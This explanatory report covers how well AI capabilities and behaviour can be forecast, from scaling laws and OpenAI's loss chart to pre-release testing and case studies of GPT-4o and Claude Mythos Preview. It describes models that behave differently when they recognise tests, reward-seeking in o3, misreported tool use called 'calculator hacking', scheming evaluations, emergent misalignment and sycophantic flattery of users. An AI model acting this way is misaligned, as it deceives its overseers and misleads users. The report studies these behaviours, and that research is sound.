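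The newest evidence suggests that some of the abruptness is real and that part of it is due to luck. Training begins from random weights, which are determined by a number called the "seed". In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a public family of language models with snapshots saved throughout training. They compared five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (individual weights), using ten seeds for each. In one task, the model read a sequence of numbers, then most of the same sequence again, and had to supply the next number. At the two largest sizes, all ten models of each size solved it. At smaller sizes, some models learned it and others of the same size never did, although they differed only in their starting weights. The models that succeeded learned it at widely different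 points in training.

Within a single run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one snapshot and the next. Baherwani and colleagues traced the jump to attention heads, the parts of a network that determine which earlier words it draws on. The repetition task requires at least two kinds of head working together, one that attends to the previous token and one that copies. When the researchers took the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump and forced them onto the model from just before it, the earlier model gained most of the ability, so it had lacked little besides the right attention patterns.

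They then built an artificial task in which they knew exactly which inputs the model needed to attend to. The model read a row of 16 ones and zeros and had to compute each digit of a second row from three digits in the first. Its total loss stayed nearly flat for long stretches, with sharp drops in between. One drop they examined came when two attention heads together learned which digits mattered for one position. Runs with different random seeds learned the positions in different orders. When the researchers biased the heads towards the right digits from the start, the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

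All this is compatible with a smooth loss curve. A language model learns a vast number of small skills, and if each appears suddenly at a different time, the average over all of them can still fall smoothly and be predictable even when the arrival of any one skill is not. Averages over random seeds also mislead. Earlier work by Zhao and colleagues, cited by Baherwani and colleagues, found that models of a given size often either solve a task reliably or fail completely, so a mean score of 50% may not be close to the score of any individual model.

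The random seed could also affect which new abilities a frontier model learns. The larger Pythia models all learned the task, but every size of model has some abilities it is only just large enough for, and for a frontier model those are the new ones. A lab could estimate the odds of a frontier model learning a given ability by training ten of them from different seeds, but no lab is going to pay for that. No one knows whether the seed matters as much at that scale, since the biggest Pythia model in the study is about a thousandth of the size of Llama 3's flagship, which Meta released in 2024.

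### Attempts at better forecasts

One way around the problem is to forecast a smoother quantity that links loss to the score. For Llama 3, Meta first used small runs to predict how much probability the model would give to the correct answers on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. Its researchers then used a second curve, fitted partly on older and larger models, to turn that probability into a score. The forecast extrapolated over a factor of 10,000 in computing power and was only slightly too low for the flagship model, which has 405 billion parameters. This was a success at large scale, but only for one multiple-choice test of fairly ordinary knowledge.

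Others look for early signs of an ability in models that do not yet have it. Snell and colleagues, in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), trained small models directly on examples of a task. This made the ability appear in weaker models, and using more examples made it appear in weaker models still. They extended this trend back to zero examples to estimate how strong a model would have to be to show the ability without such training. In some cases they could tell whether a model trained with up to four times the computing power would have it. That range is much smaller than the factor of 10,000 over which OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss. The method also requires someone to think of the ability first.

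A third approach gives up on average performance and asks how good a model of a given size can be made. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, gathered test results for about 5,000 existing versions of open models and tested over 2,000 more themselves. For each of six benchmarks they fitted an S-shaped curve that 98% of the models should fall below:

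q(z) = y₀ + Kσ(c + βz)

Here z is the logarithm of the computing power used in pretraining, σ is the S-shaped function, y₀ is the lowest score, K is the difference between the lowest score and the highest, and c and β set where and how steeply the curve rises. For a model pretrained with 10²⁴ operations, the curves give an attainable score of about 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard mathematics and 42% on graduate-level science questions.

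They fitted each curve to models from one period and checked it against models released in the next. On four benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and reasoning, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics the share fell further short, because developers kept finding ways to get higher scores from the same pretraining. In mathematics and instruction following, the raw pretrained models also scored well below what later training could reach.

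These results show that last quarter's curve usually works for next quarter's models of similar size, but not whether it would work for a model bigger than any before it. The periods in the main test were mostly three months long, and Zhang and colleagues compared only models within the range of computing power they had already seen, to avoid extrapolating. The curve was also only modestly better than a flat line that ignored computing power, with an average error across all the benchmarks of 2.2 points against 3.6.

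Most of this work uses models far below the frontier, partly because academics cannot afford larger ones and partly because the labs don't publish their own forecasts. The record is mixed even at small scale. In 2025, Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed published results and found that scores on specific tasks followed a simple scaling law only 39% of the time.

### One forecast, scored

In February 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, published *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. In it, Pimpale and colleagues predicted how models would score at the start of 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults that a model must repair. They based the forecast on chatbot ratings rather than loss. The ratings came from people's votes between pairs of anonymous chatbots. Pimpale and colleagues projected how the best models'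 ratings would rise with release date, then converted the ratings into benchmark scores.

They gave two figures. With low elicitation, meaning a simple general-purpose agent, they expected 54%. With the best available set-up they expected 87%.

| Set-up | Forecast for early 2026 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Low elicitation | 54% | about 74% |
| High elicitation | 87% | about 81% |

Both actual figures are for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Anthropic reported 80.9% with its own set-up. The benchmark's maintainers got 74.4% with a minimal agent that can do little more than type commands. That agent is the closest match to Apollo's low-elicitation case, though not an exact one.

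The forecast for the top score, made a year ahead, was decent at six points too high. The low-elicitation forecast was 20 points too low. Apollo expected the two set-ups to differ by 33 points, but they differed by about six. Models had learned in training to do much of what used to require scaffolding built by engineers. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method did not account for the newest reasoning techniques.

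Even a correct forecast of the benchmark score would have overstated how useful the models were. In a March 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the recent AI solutions that passed the benchmark's tests.

### The break in OpenAI's loss record

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), released by OpenAI on 22 November 2026, reports the losses of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. It is the best public evidence yet on how frontier losses behave. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted labs to use loss as a basis for shared limits. He wrote that publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood.

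The table gives the losses as log-perplexity, which is another name for the loss described above. Raising e to that power gives the perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports the figures, and *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) summarises in Chinese the abilities that Pachocki linked to them.

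| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities at that level |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | below about 2.2 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to long-open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

The first ChatGPT in effect chose among 2.7 tokens at each step, and a model that solves open problems in mathematics still chooses among 2.1. Nobody could have worked out the capabilities in the right-hand column from the numbers in the left-hand one. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark, made when the chart came out, that no one on Earth had predicted which capabilities would fall where on the scale. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between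 0.68 and 0.70, but he does not know what they will be, and he says there are not yet tests for them.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 released models on the chart. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Extending the earlier line from February would have predicted a drop of less than 0.02 by November, whereas the later line gives about 0.12. The difference, about 0.10, is larger than the whole drop in loss from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

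Standard scaling laws instead predict smaller and smaller yearly falls if a lab's computing power grows by a constant factor, because the gap above the floor shrinks by the same percentage each year. If b is 0.15 and computing power grows tenfold each year, a gap of 0.40 would fall by 0.12 in the first year, 0.08 in the second and 0.06 in the third. For the fall to become seven times steeper, either computing power had to start growing far faster or OpenAI had to find a much better training recipe.

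The explanations for the break lead to very different forecasts. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, with AI contributing to the research, in which case the steep line could continue or get steeper. A commenter called gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the break can be explained by OpenAI catching up. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. On gw's account, the company fixed its problems, applied what it had learned in the meantime, and used computing power it already had, so progress should slow down once the backlog is gone. gw thinks METR should have treated this as the default explanation, which seems fair. The data cover only thirteen models, with just a few after the break, so they can't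 show which explanation is right.

Measurement problems may also partly explain the break. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which affects the average. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that it has little test data. Mowshowitz doubts that these problems explain the break, and they would have to be large to do so, since the change in tokens came well before 2026.

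The break shows that extending a line through release dates is unreliable, but it does not show that scaling laws failed. OpenAI may have trained small models with the new recipe in 2025, fitted a new curve and predicted the result very closely. The published chart has dates on its horizontal axis. Raschka would still like to see the same plot with training computation instead, which would let outsiders distinguish a better recipe from a bigger computing budget. Insiders therefore have a large advantage in forecasting loss.

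Their advantage is also limited because the floor is unknown. Pachocki suggests that as models approach it, tiny drops in loss could bring large gains in intelligence. A fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.68 would close half the remaining gap if the floor is 0.60, but about a sixth if it is 0.30. The gain in ability might be very different in the two cases, and OpenAI does not know which is closer to the truth. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) had already written in September that his company tries to make testable predictions, but that its largest training runs are still experiments and "we are sometimes surprised by their results."

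### Why reinforcement learning is harder to extrapolate

Everything so far concerns the model before reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of its ability. GPT-4o and o3, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, had roughly the same pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Anyone tracking only the loss over that period would have concluded that OpenAI's models were barely improving.

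In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but acknowledges that it does not depend at all on later training. It is also unclear how much more capable later training alone could make models. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers.

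The results of reinforcement learning can be forecast to some extent. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on experiments and found that performance follows an S-shaped curve during training. They fitted the curve to the early part of a run and correctly predicted its performance up to 100,000 processor hours. But the predictions were for held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems, and different training recipes plateaued at different levels of performance, so the work supports forecasts for a known recipe on a known kind of task.

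Extending results from a small model to a large one is harder, because reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to reward. Suppose a small model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, and training allows 64 attempts. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9999⁶⁴, or about 0.6%, so the model almost never gets a reward and learns next to nothing. A larger model that solves the problem once in 100 attempts has a 47% chance of a reward, and can start improving. Small runs would show no improvement on this problem until the model is large enough to learn it. The same applies to unwanted tricks, such as the shortcuts that Anthropic's older models were too weak to find.

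Reinforcement learning also has no single measure that covers every task, as next-token loss does for pretraining. Each training task has its own reward, and the gains depend on which tasks the developer picks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tracks four measures of progress, and all but one sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was an index built from WeirdML, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions.

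The timing is no easier to predict from trends. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models each had one speed-up, to roughly twice the earlier pace, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Nostalgebraist thinks the most likely explanation is that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later. An outsider with perfect data on both companies' pretraining could not have predicted when either change would come. Staff planning the training could have predicted this at least roughly, but would still have had to guess how much the training would help.

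## Experiments on predicting behaviour before release

Developers can't predict a model's behaviour from its loss curve, so they test the finished model and assume it will keep behaving as it did in the tests. Several groups have checked this assumption and found that it holds up better for common faults in ordinary conversations than for rare or strategic faults.

### Rare failures and small samples

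Suppose a model gives dangerous advice once in every million queries. The chance that testers see this at least once in 10,000 tests is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%, so they may conclude that the model is safe. If the public then sends the model ten million queries a day, it will give dangerous advice about ten times a day.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while released models handle billions a day. By the same arithmetic as for Astra's coding tasks, 10,000 test queries without a failure give 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A model handling ten million queries a day could still fail 3,000 times a day at that rate.

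How much this matters depends on the failure. Ten rude answers a day would be a minor problem, but ten working recipes for a nerve agent would be a disaster.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, looked for a way to get more information from each test. A tester who tries a query once learns only whether the model refused that time. The model may refuse two queries even though one would get a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries and the other once in a billion. The researchers call the chance of a harmful answer the query's "elicitation probability", p. Most of the risk after release usually comes from the few queries with the highest p.

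To forecast how bad the worst query will be in a much larger batch, they convert each p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that the highest scores should follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of queries scoring above ψ, then for high scores

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability p of 10⁻⁶ of getting a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in queries has multiplied the exponent by two-thirds, and on a straight line each further tenfold increase does the same. The worst of 10,000 queries should therefore get a harmful answer about once in 460 tries, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. The testers may have seen only refusals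 up to that point.

To check the method, the researchers had a version of Claude without safeguards write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used the word probabilities of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models to calculate how likely each was to produce a particular piece of harmful text, without waiting for the text to appear. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

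That is good for an event nobody has observed, though some of the misses were large. Forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of about 50 on average across all the settings tested, but many of the probabilities were so small that this made little practical difference. Underestimates are the dangerous errors, because they give developers false reassurance. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of just the highest ones.

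The researchers also tested the method on misaligned actions. They wrote 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that give a model a particular job) and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts were off by five percentage points on average. Forecasts are most needed when no prompt in the test has made the model favour the bad answer, and in those cases they were off by 14 points.

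These results concern a model that already exists and a behaviour someone has thought to look for. The test queries have to come from the same source as the later ones, but people trying to misuse a model change their approach when their first attempts fail. The largest extrapolation in the study was about a thousandfold. Jones and colleagues think going to billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation on their chart, but from a test of 1,000 queries that is a millionfold increase. The method deserves some trust at the scale they tested and less beyond it.

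### Replaying real conversations

Test questions also tend to differ from what people ask in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI tried to get around this. OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about using a tool. The rate of each kind in these replies was the forecast for its rate after release. Once the model was released, OpenAI graded real traffic the same way and compared the rates.

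The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4 the researchers froze their forecasts before looking at the results, although they had updated the software after the model's release. For earlier models they worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted.

The replays usually predicted correctly whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common. In 13 cases the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 and OpenAI also had results from its usual tests, which use prompts chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. The replays got the direction right in 12 of these cases and the usual tests in seven, which is about what would be expected from guessing.

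The replays did less well against a forecast that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, they were closer in 11 of 20 categories and no better on average. In many categories GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2, which made the no-change forecast hard to beat. It matters more whether a method can predict changes, and the replays were closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

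The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They traced their largest errors mainly to differences between the replay software and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. However, they found the problem only by checking against real traffic, and the next release could have a different one.

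Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. An automated search through replayed conversations would have found it before release, even though nobody had been looking for it. This is an advantage over Anthropic's method, which requires someone to specify the behaviour to test for, but the evidence comes from a single fault that was fairly common.

Agents are harder to replay because they change things as they work. Testing an unreleased model in a live system could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, such as deleting files. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff. A judging model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. With a basic imitation, it mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the imitator also had a copy of the code, records of earlier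 tool use and read-only access to the network, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Replaying GPT-5.4's own sessions also gave misbehaviour rates similar to the real ones. These results show that the simulation is realistic, which is necessary but not sufficient for a good forecast of the next agent's behaviour.

Williams and colleagues also measured how much private data improves the forecasts. They repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 1.75 on average with recent private data and 2.44 with WildChat. Forecasts from WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would behave better about 64% of the time. Insiders predict better here, but the gap is smaller than one might expect given how much chatbot use has changed since 2023.

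Even the insiders' version will usually miss very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. A new model may also let people do things they never tried with the old one, and old conversations won't include those. Sheahan (2026) accepts in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures appear only under the full range of real use.

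After incidents led OpenAI to pause internal use of a model, it wrote new tests based on failures in its long-running agents. Better results on these tests were associated with safer behaviour in production. So tests can predict behaviour when they closely resemble the work a model does, but a test based on an incident could not have predicted that incident.

### Early-warning tests and elicitation

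Companies' safety policies often rely on precursor tests to warn of a dangerous ability before it arrives. These tests measure simpler skills that a model should need first. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) examines how well Apollo's own precursor tests predicted scheming.

In May 2024 Apollo wrote precursor tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what developers or users want. Some of the tests required a model to reason about itself. In one, the model had to write an email containing a certain word, notice that a filter was scrambling the word, and switch off the filter. Others required the model to track what someone else knew, for example by organising a party without letting the user find out the baby's sex. In December 2024 Apollo published tests of scheming itself, in which a model with a strong goal discovers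 that its developers want something else.

Apollo later ran 22 models through both sets, 100 times per test. If precursor scores predicted scheming, a company could rely on a rule such as "a model that averages 0.3 on the precursors will not score above 0.1 on scheming". Apollo tried a grid of such thresholds. Rules that had few exceptions were often almost trivially true, and many of the useful ones missed models that schemed. Precursor scores explained little of the variation in scheming scores. The easy versions of the precursors had some predictive value, while scores on the hard versions were either unrelated to scheming or higher for models that schemed less.

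Apollo calls this a small piece of evidence and less rigorous than its published papers. Other precursors may work better. But Apollo already had the scheming results when it did the analysis, and a company using precursors to make real predictions would not. The difficulty is partly that the scheming tests measure both ability and inclination. General capability correlated strongly with the precursor scores (0.82) but only weakly with the scheming scores (0.41, not statistically significant).

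The hard precursors failed because models can score poorly for lack of a hint, a more mundane problem that affects capability tests in general. The hard version of the email test gave no hint that something was altering the model's output, and even very capable models often never checked and scored zero. In the easy version, models were told about the filter and where to find the list of blocked words. Across the precursor tasks, models scored higher on the easy version than on the medium one about 76% of the time. A model that scores zero on the hard version may therefore succeed with one sentence of advice, and millions of people will be offering it advice after release.

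Testers can search for better prompts or train the model to show the behaviour, but neither method reliably establishes the limit of what the model can do. Jones and colleagues point out that testers can miss a behaviour if they search in the wrong place or stop at a mediocre prompt. They can also find behaviour so contrived that no user would ever trigger it. Failing to find a behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a model can't produce it, and that evidence gets weaker as users find better tools and prompts.

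### Models that recognise a test

Tests can also mislead when the model recognises them, as Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did. To measure how easily GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use, Williams and colleagues showed a fresh copy of the model full transcripts and asked it to classify each one.

| Measure on GPT-5.2 | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Scheming tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% |
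| Model reasoned in writing that it was in a test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% |
| Model reasoned in writing about how it would be judged | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% |

It recognised at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of conventional tests, including ordinary coding and mathematics. It usually relied on crude clues, such as exam-style wording or a request to put the answer in a file called solution.py.

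A model may be able to spot a test when asked without thinking about it unprompted, so the second and third rows are the better guide to what the model was doing. They probably undercount, because they cover only what the model wrote down. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic result on Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor that reads the model's internal activations found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one.

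A hypothetical extreme case shows how badly this could distort a forecast. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1% of the tasks it takes to be real and never on tasks it takes to be tests. It recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests. Testers would measure one failure in 10,000 tasks, while users would meet roughly one in 105. Running more tests wouldn't correct the estimate, because a larger sample reduces random error but not bias.

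The evidence from real models is less clear. GPT-5.2 often wrote about how it would be judged, but that doesn't mean it would have behaved worse if it hadn't. A grader did judge, though, that such thoughts influenced the model's decisions more often in the alignment tests than in the replays. Replayed conversations avoid most of the problem because they contain the same clues as real ones. They are less useful for extreme situations, such as a model having a chance to copy itself out of the company, because such situations rarely arise in ordinary conversations.

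### Predicting what training will do

The methods described so far need a finished model to test. Developers would also like to predict how a change in training will alter a model's behaviour, but researchers have a poor record of doing this.

The best-known failure is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad task makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports results for three models, each fine-tuned on harmful material from a single field (medicine, finance or sport). The models answered 168 prompts from outside those fields, eight times each. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the finance model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

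Owain Evans, who helped discover the effect, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he knew of no theory that had predicted it. His group had also described the experiment to people and asked them to guess the outcome, without revealing that it was surprising, and they did not expect it.

It was right to ask researchers beforehand, because almost any result seems obvious once people know it. But Evans called it "a little survey", and his group chose the question because the answer had surprised them, so it is weak evidence of how often researchers guess right in general. It does show that they can miss a large and dangerous effect of a simple change in training. Developers who know about the effect can now test for it, so this kind of prediction improves with experience, even without a theory.

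Reinforcement learning raises a similar question on a much larger scale, because a model may learn to pursue whatever its grader, usually an automatic process, scores highly instead of doing what people want. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that tries to do what people want, so no ordinary test can distinguish them.

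The researchers separated the two motives by changing what a model believed about its grader and its developers. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other copy's, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership preferred finishing the task. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model that cares about what its developers want should keep the promise more often when it believes that they prefer honesty, while a reward-seeker should keep it more often when it believes that the grader rewards honesty.

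They applied this method to snapshots from the training of o3. An early snapshot broke the promise 40% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%. The model's honesty had come to depend heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. They saw a similar trend across 14 coding tests of harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. They had first checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom the model had been trained to please each time.

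This is strong evidence about one training run. The snapshots had no safety training, so they were not the o3 that the public used, and the tests mostly covered coding. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. That was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that this kind of training doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking. However, OpenAI found that reasoning about grading and oversight increased during training in both o3 and newer models.

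Reward-seeking also undermines the tests meant to detect it. Some models recognised a choice between the grader and the user as a test, and at least one picked the user, reasoning that graders would reward that choice. This is partly why Højmark and colleagues planted the beliefs through training instead of stating them in the prompt.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) attempts to explain such changes well enough to predict them. Van der Weij and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, set out a mathematical framework for which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and test it on several training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL*, which describes an earlier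 toy model, proposes much the same hypothesis.

If a lab spends 1,000 training updates on a single environment, all of them can reinforce a trick that works only there. If it spreads them over 100 environments, about ten updates can reinforce each local trick, while all 1,000 can reinforce the habit of working out what the grader rewards. That habit can then overtake the local tricks even if it was rare to begin with. In the toy model, the rarer the habit is at the start, the more varied the training must be for this to happen.

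A lab could test this prediction before a model exists because it knows how varied the training will be, which outsiders mostly don't. If the prediction holds for frontier models, developers could make models more reward-seeking when they broaden training to make them more useful. A developer who accepted the prediction would expect the next model to side with its grader more often, but still wouldn't know whether it would break 40% of its promises or 87%.

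## Cases in which a model surprised its developer

Experiments measure how far forecasts miss on average. Case reports are messier, but they cover things that no experiment does, such as what a company decides when its testers' judgments conflict with its measurements. In some cases a model could do more or less than its developer expected, and in others it behaved in ways the developer didn't expect.

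### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users. The company had not announced the update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data and a new way of using feedback from users.

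The combined model also did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it. But some of the experienced staff who talk to each new model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", felt that its behaviour was slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged flattery. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for a while, and its published rules for models discourage flattery, but none of its launch tests measured it. The company gave the positive results more weight than the staff's vague unease and launched the model.

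The user trial was a poor test of whether the update was better. People tend to like a model that agrees with them, so flattery should win it more thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side comparisons. OpenAI would have seen a good result whether the update was better or merely more flattering.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on 24 April and finished the next day, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Staff monitored early use and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI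 had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it."

OpenAI's early explanation was that the changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. If so, testing each change separately could not have revealed the problem. OpenAI added flattery to its launch tests and promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also conceded that "we can't predict every issue."

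The testers' unease was a better predictor of the model's problems than the metrics were. This doesn't show that such impressions are reliable, because OpenAI has not published how often its testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out fine.

### Claude Mythos Preview's skill at hacking

Early signs in training led Anthropic to expect very strong general capabilities from Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic was concerned enough to hold its first 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use a model widely. The model passed, and staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026.

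The company's tests then showed a leap in hacking ability. On Cybench, a set of challenges from hacking competitions, the model solved all 35 problems Anthropic used, in all ten attempts, so the test could no longer show how good it was. On CyberGym, which asks a model to reproduce 1,507 known flaws in real software, it scored 83%, against 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. The biggest change was in work on real software, where Mythos Preview found unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers with little human guidance, and in many cases turned them into working attacks. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) were most concerned that the model could combine the pieces into a complete attack.

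Anthropic seems to have expected a strong model but not to have foreseen how strong it would be at security tasks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company had not trained the model on such tasks, and the skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. Forecasters also had very little to extrapolate from, because the previous model, Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts.

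An attentive outsider could have predicted that some model would soon be much better at hacking, but would have had trouble saying which one or by how much. OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) records that OpenAI publicly warned in December 2025 that its next models could pose high cybersecurity risks. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had tracked AI hacking abilities since 2023, tested Mythos Preview and judged it a step up in a field that was already improving quickly.

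On Anthropic's own index of general capability, progress in the period leading up to Mythos Preview was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on which earlier model marks the start of the faster period. The estimate is rough, partly because few benchmarks are hard enough to place the model precisely. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to advances made by its human researchers, and keeps the details private. Staff who knew about those advances could have expected a jump that outsiders could not have predicted from any public trend line.

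The public learned of the model on 7 April, six weeks after staff started using it. Anthropic gave access only to a group of organisations that included Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before similar models became widely available. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse, but Anthropic based its decision on much more concrete evidence of danger.

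Anthropic's safety policy did not require this restriction. The policy covered the dangers the company took most seriously, and under it the company assessed the model for help with chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by a misaligned model, and the automation of research. Anthropic withheld the model mainly because of a different danger. By June it had a more lasting arrangement, releasing its next Mythos model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, because of the model's capabilities (Anthropic, 2026).

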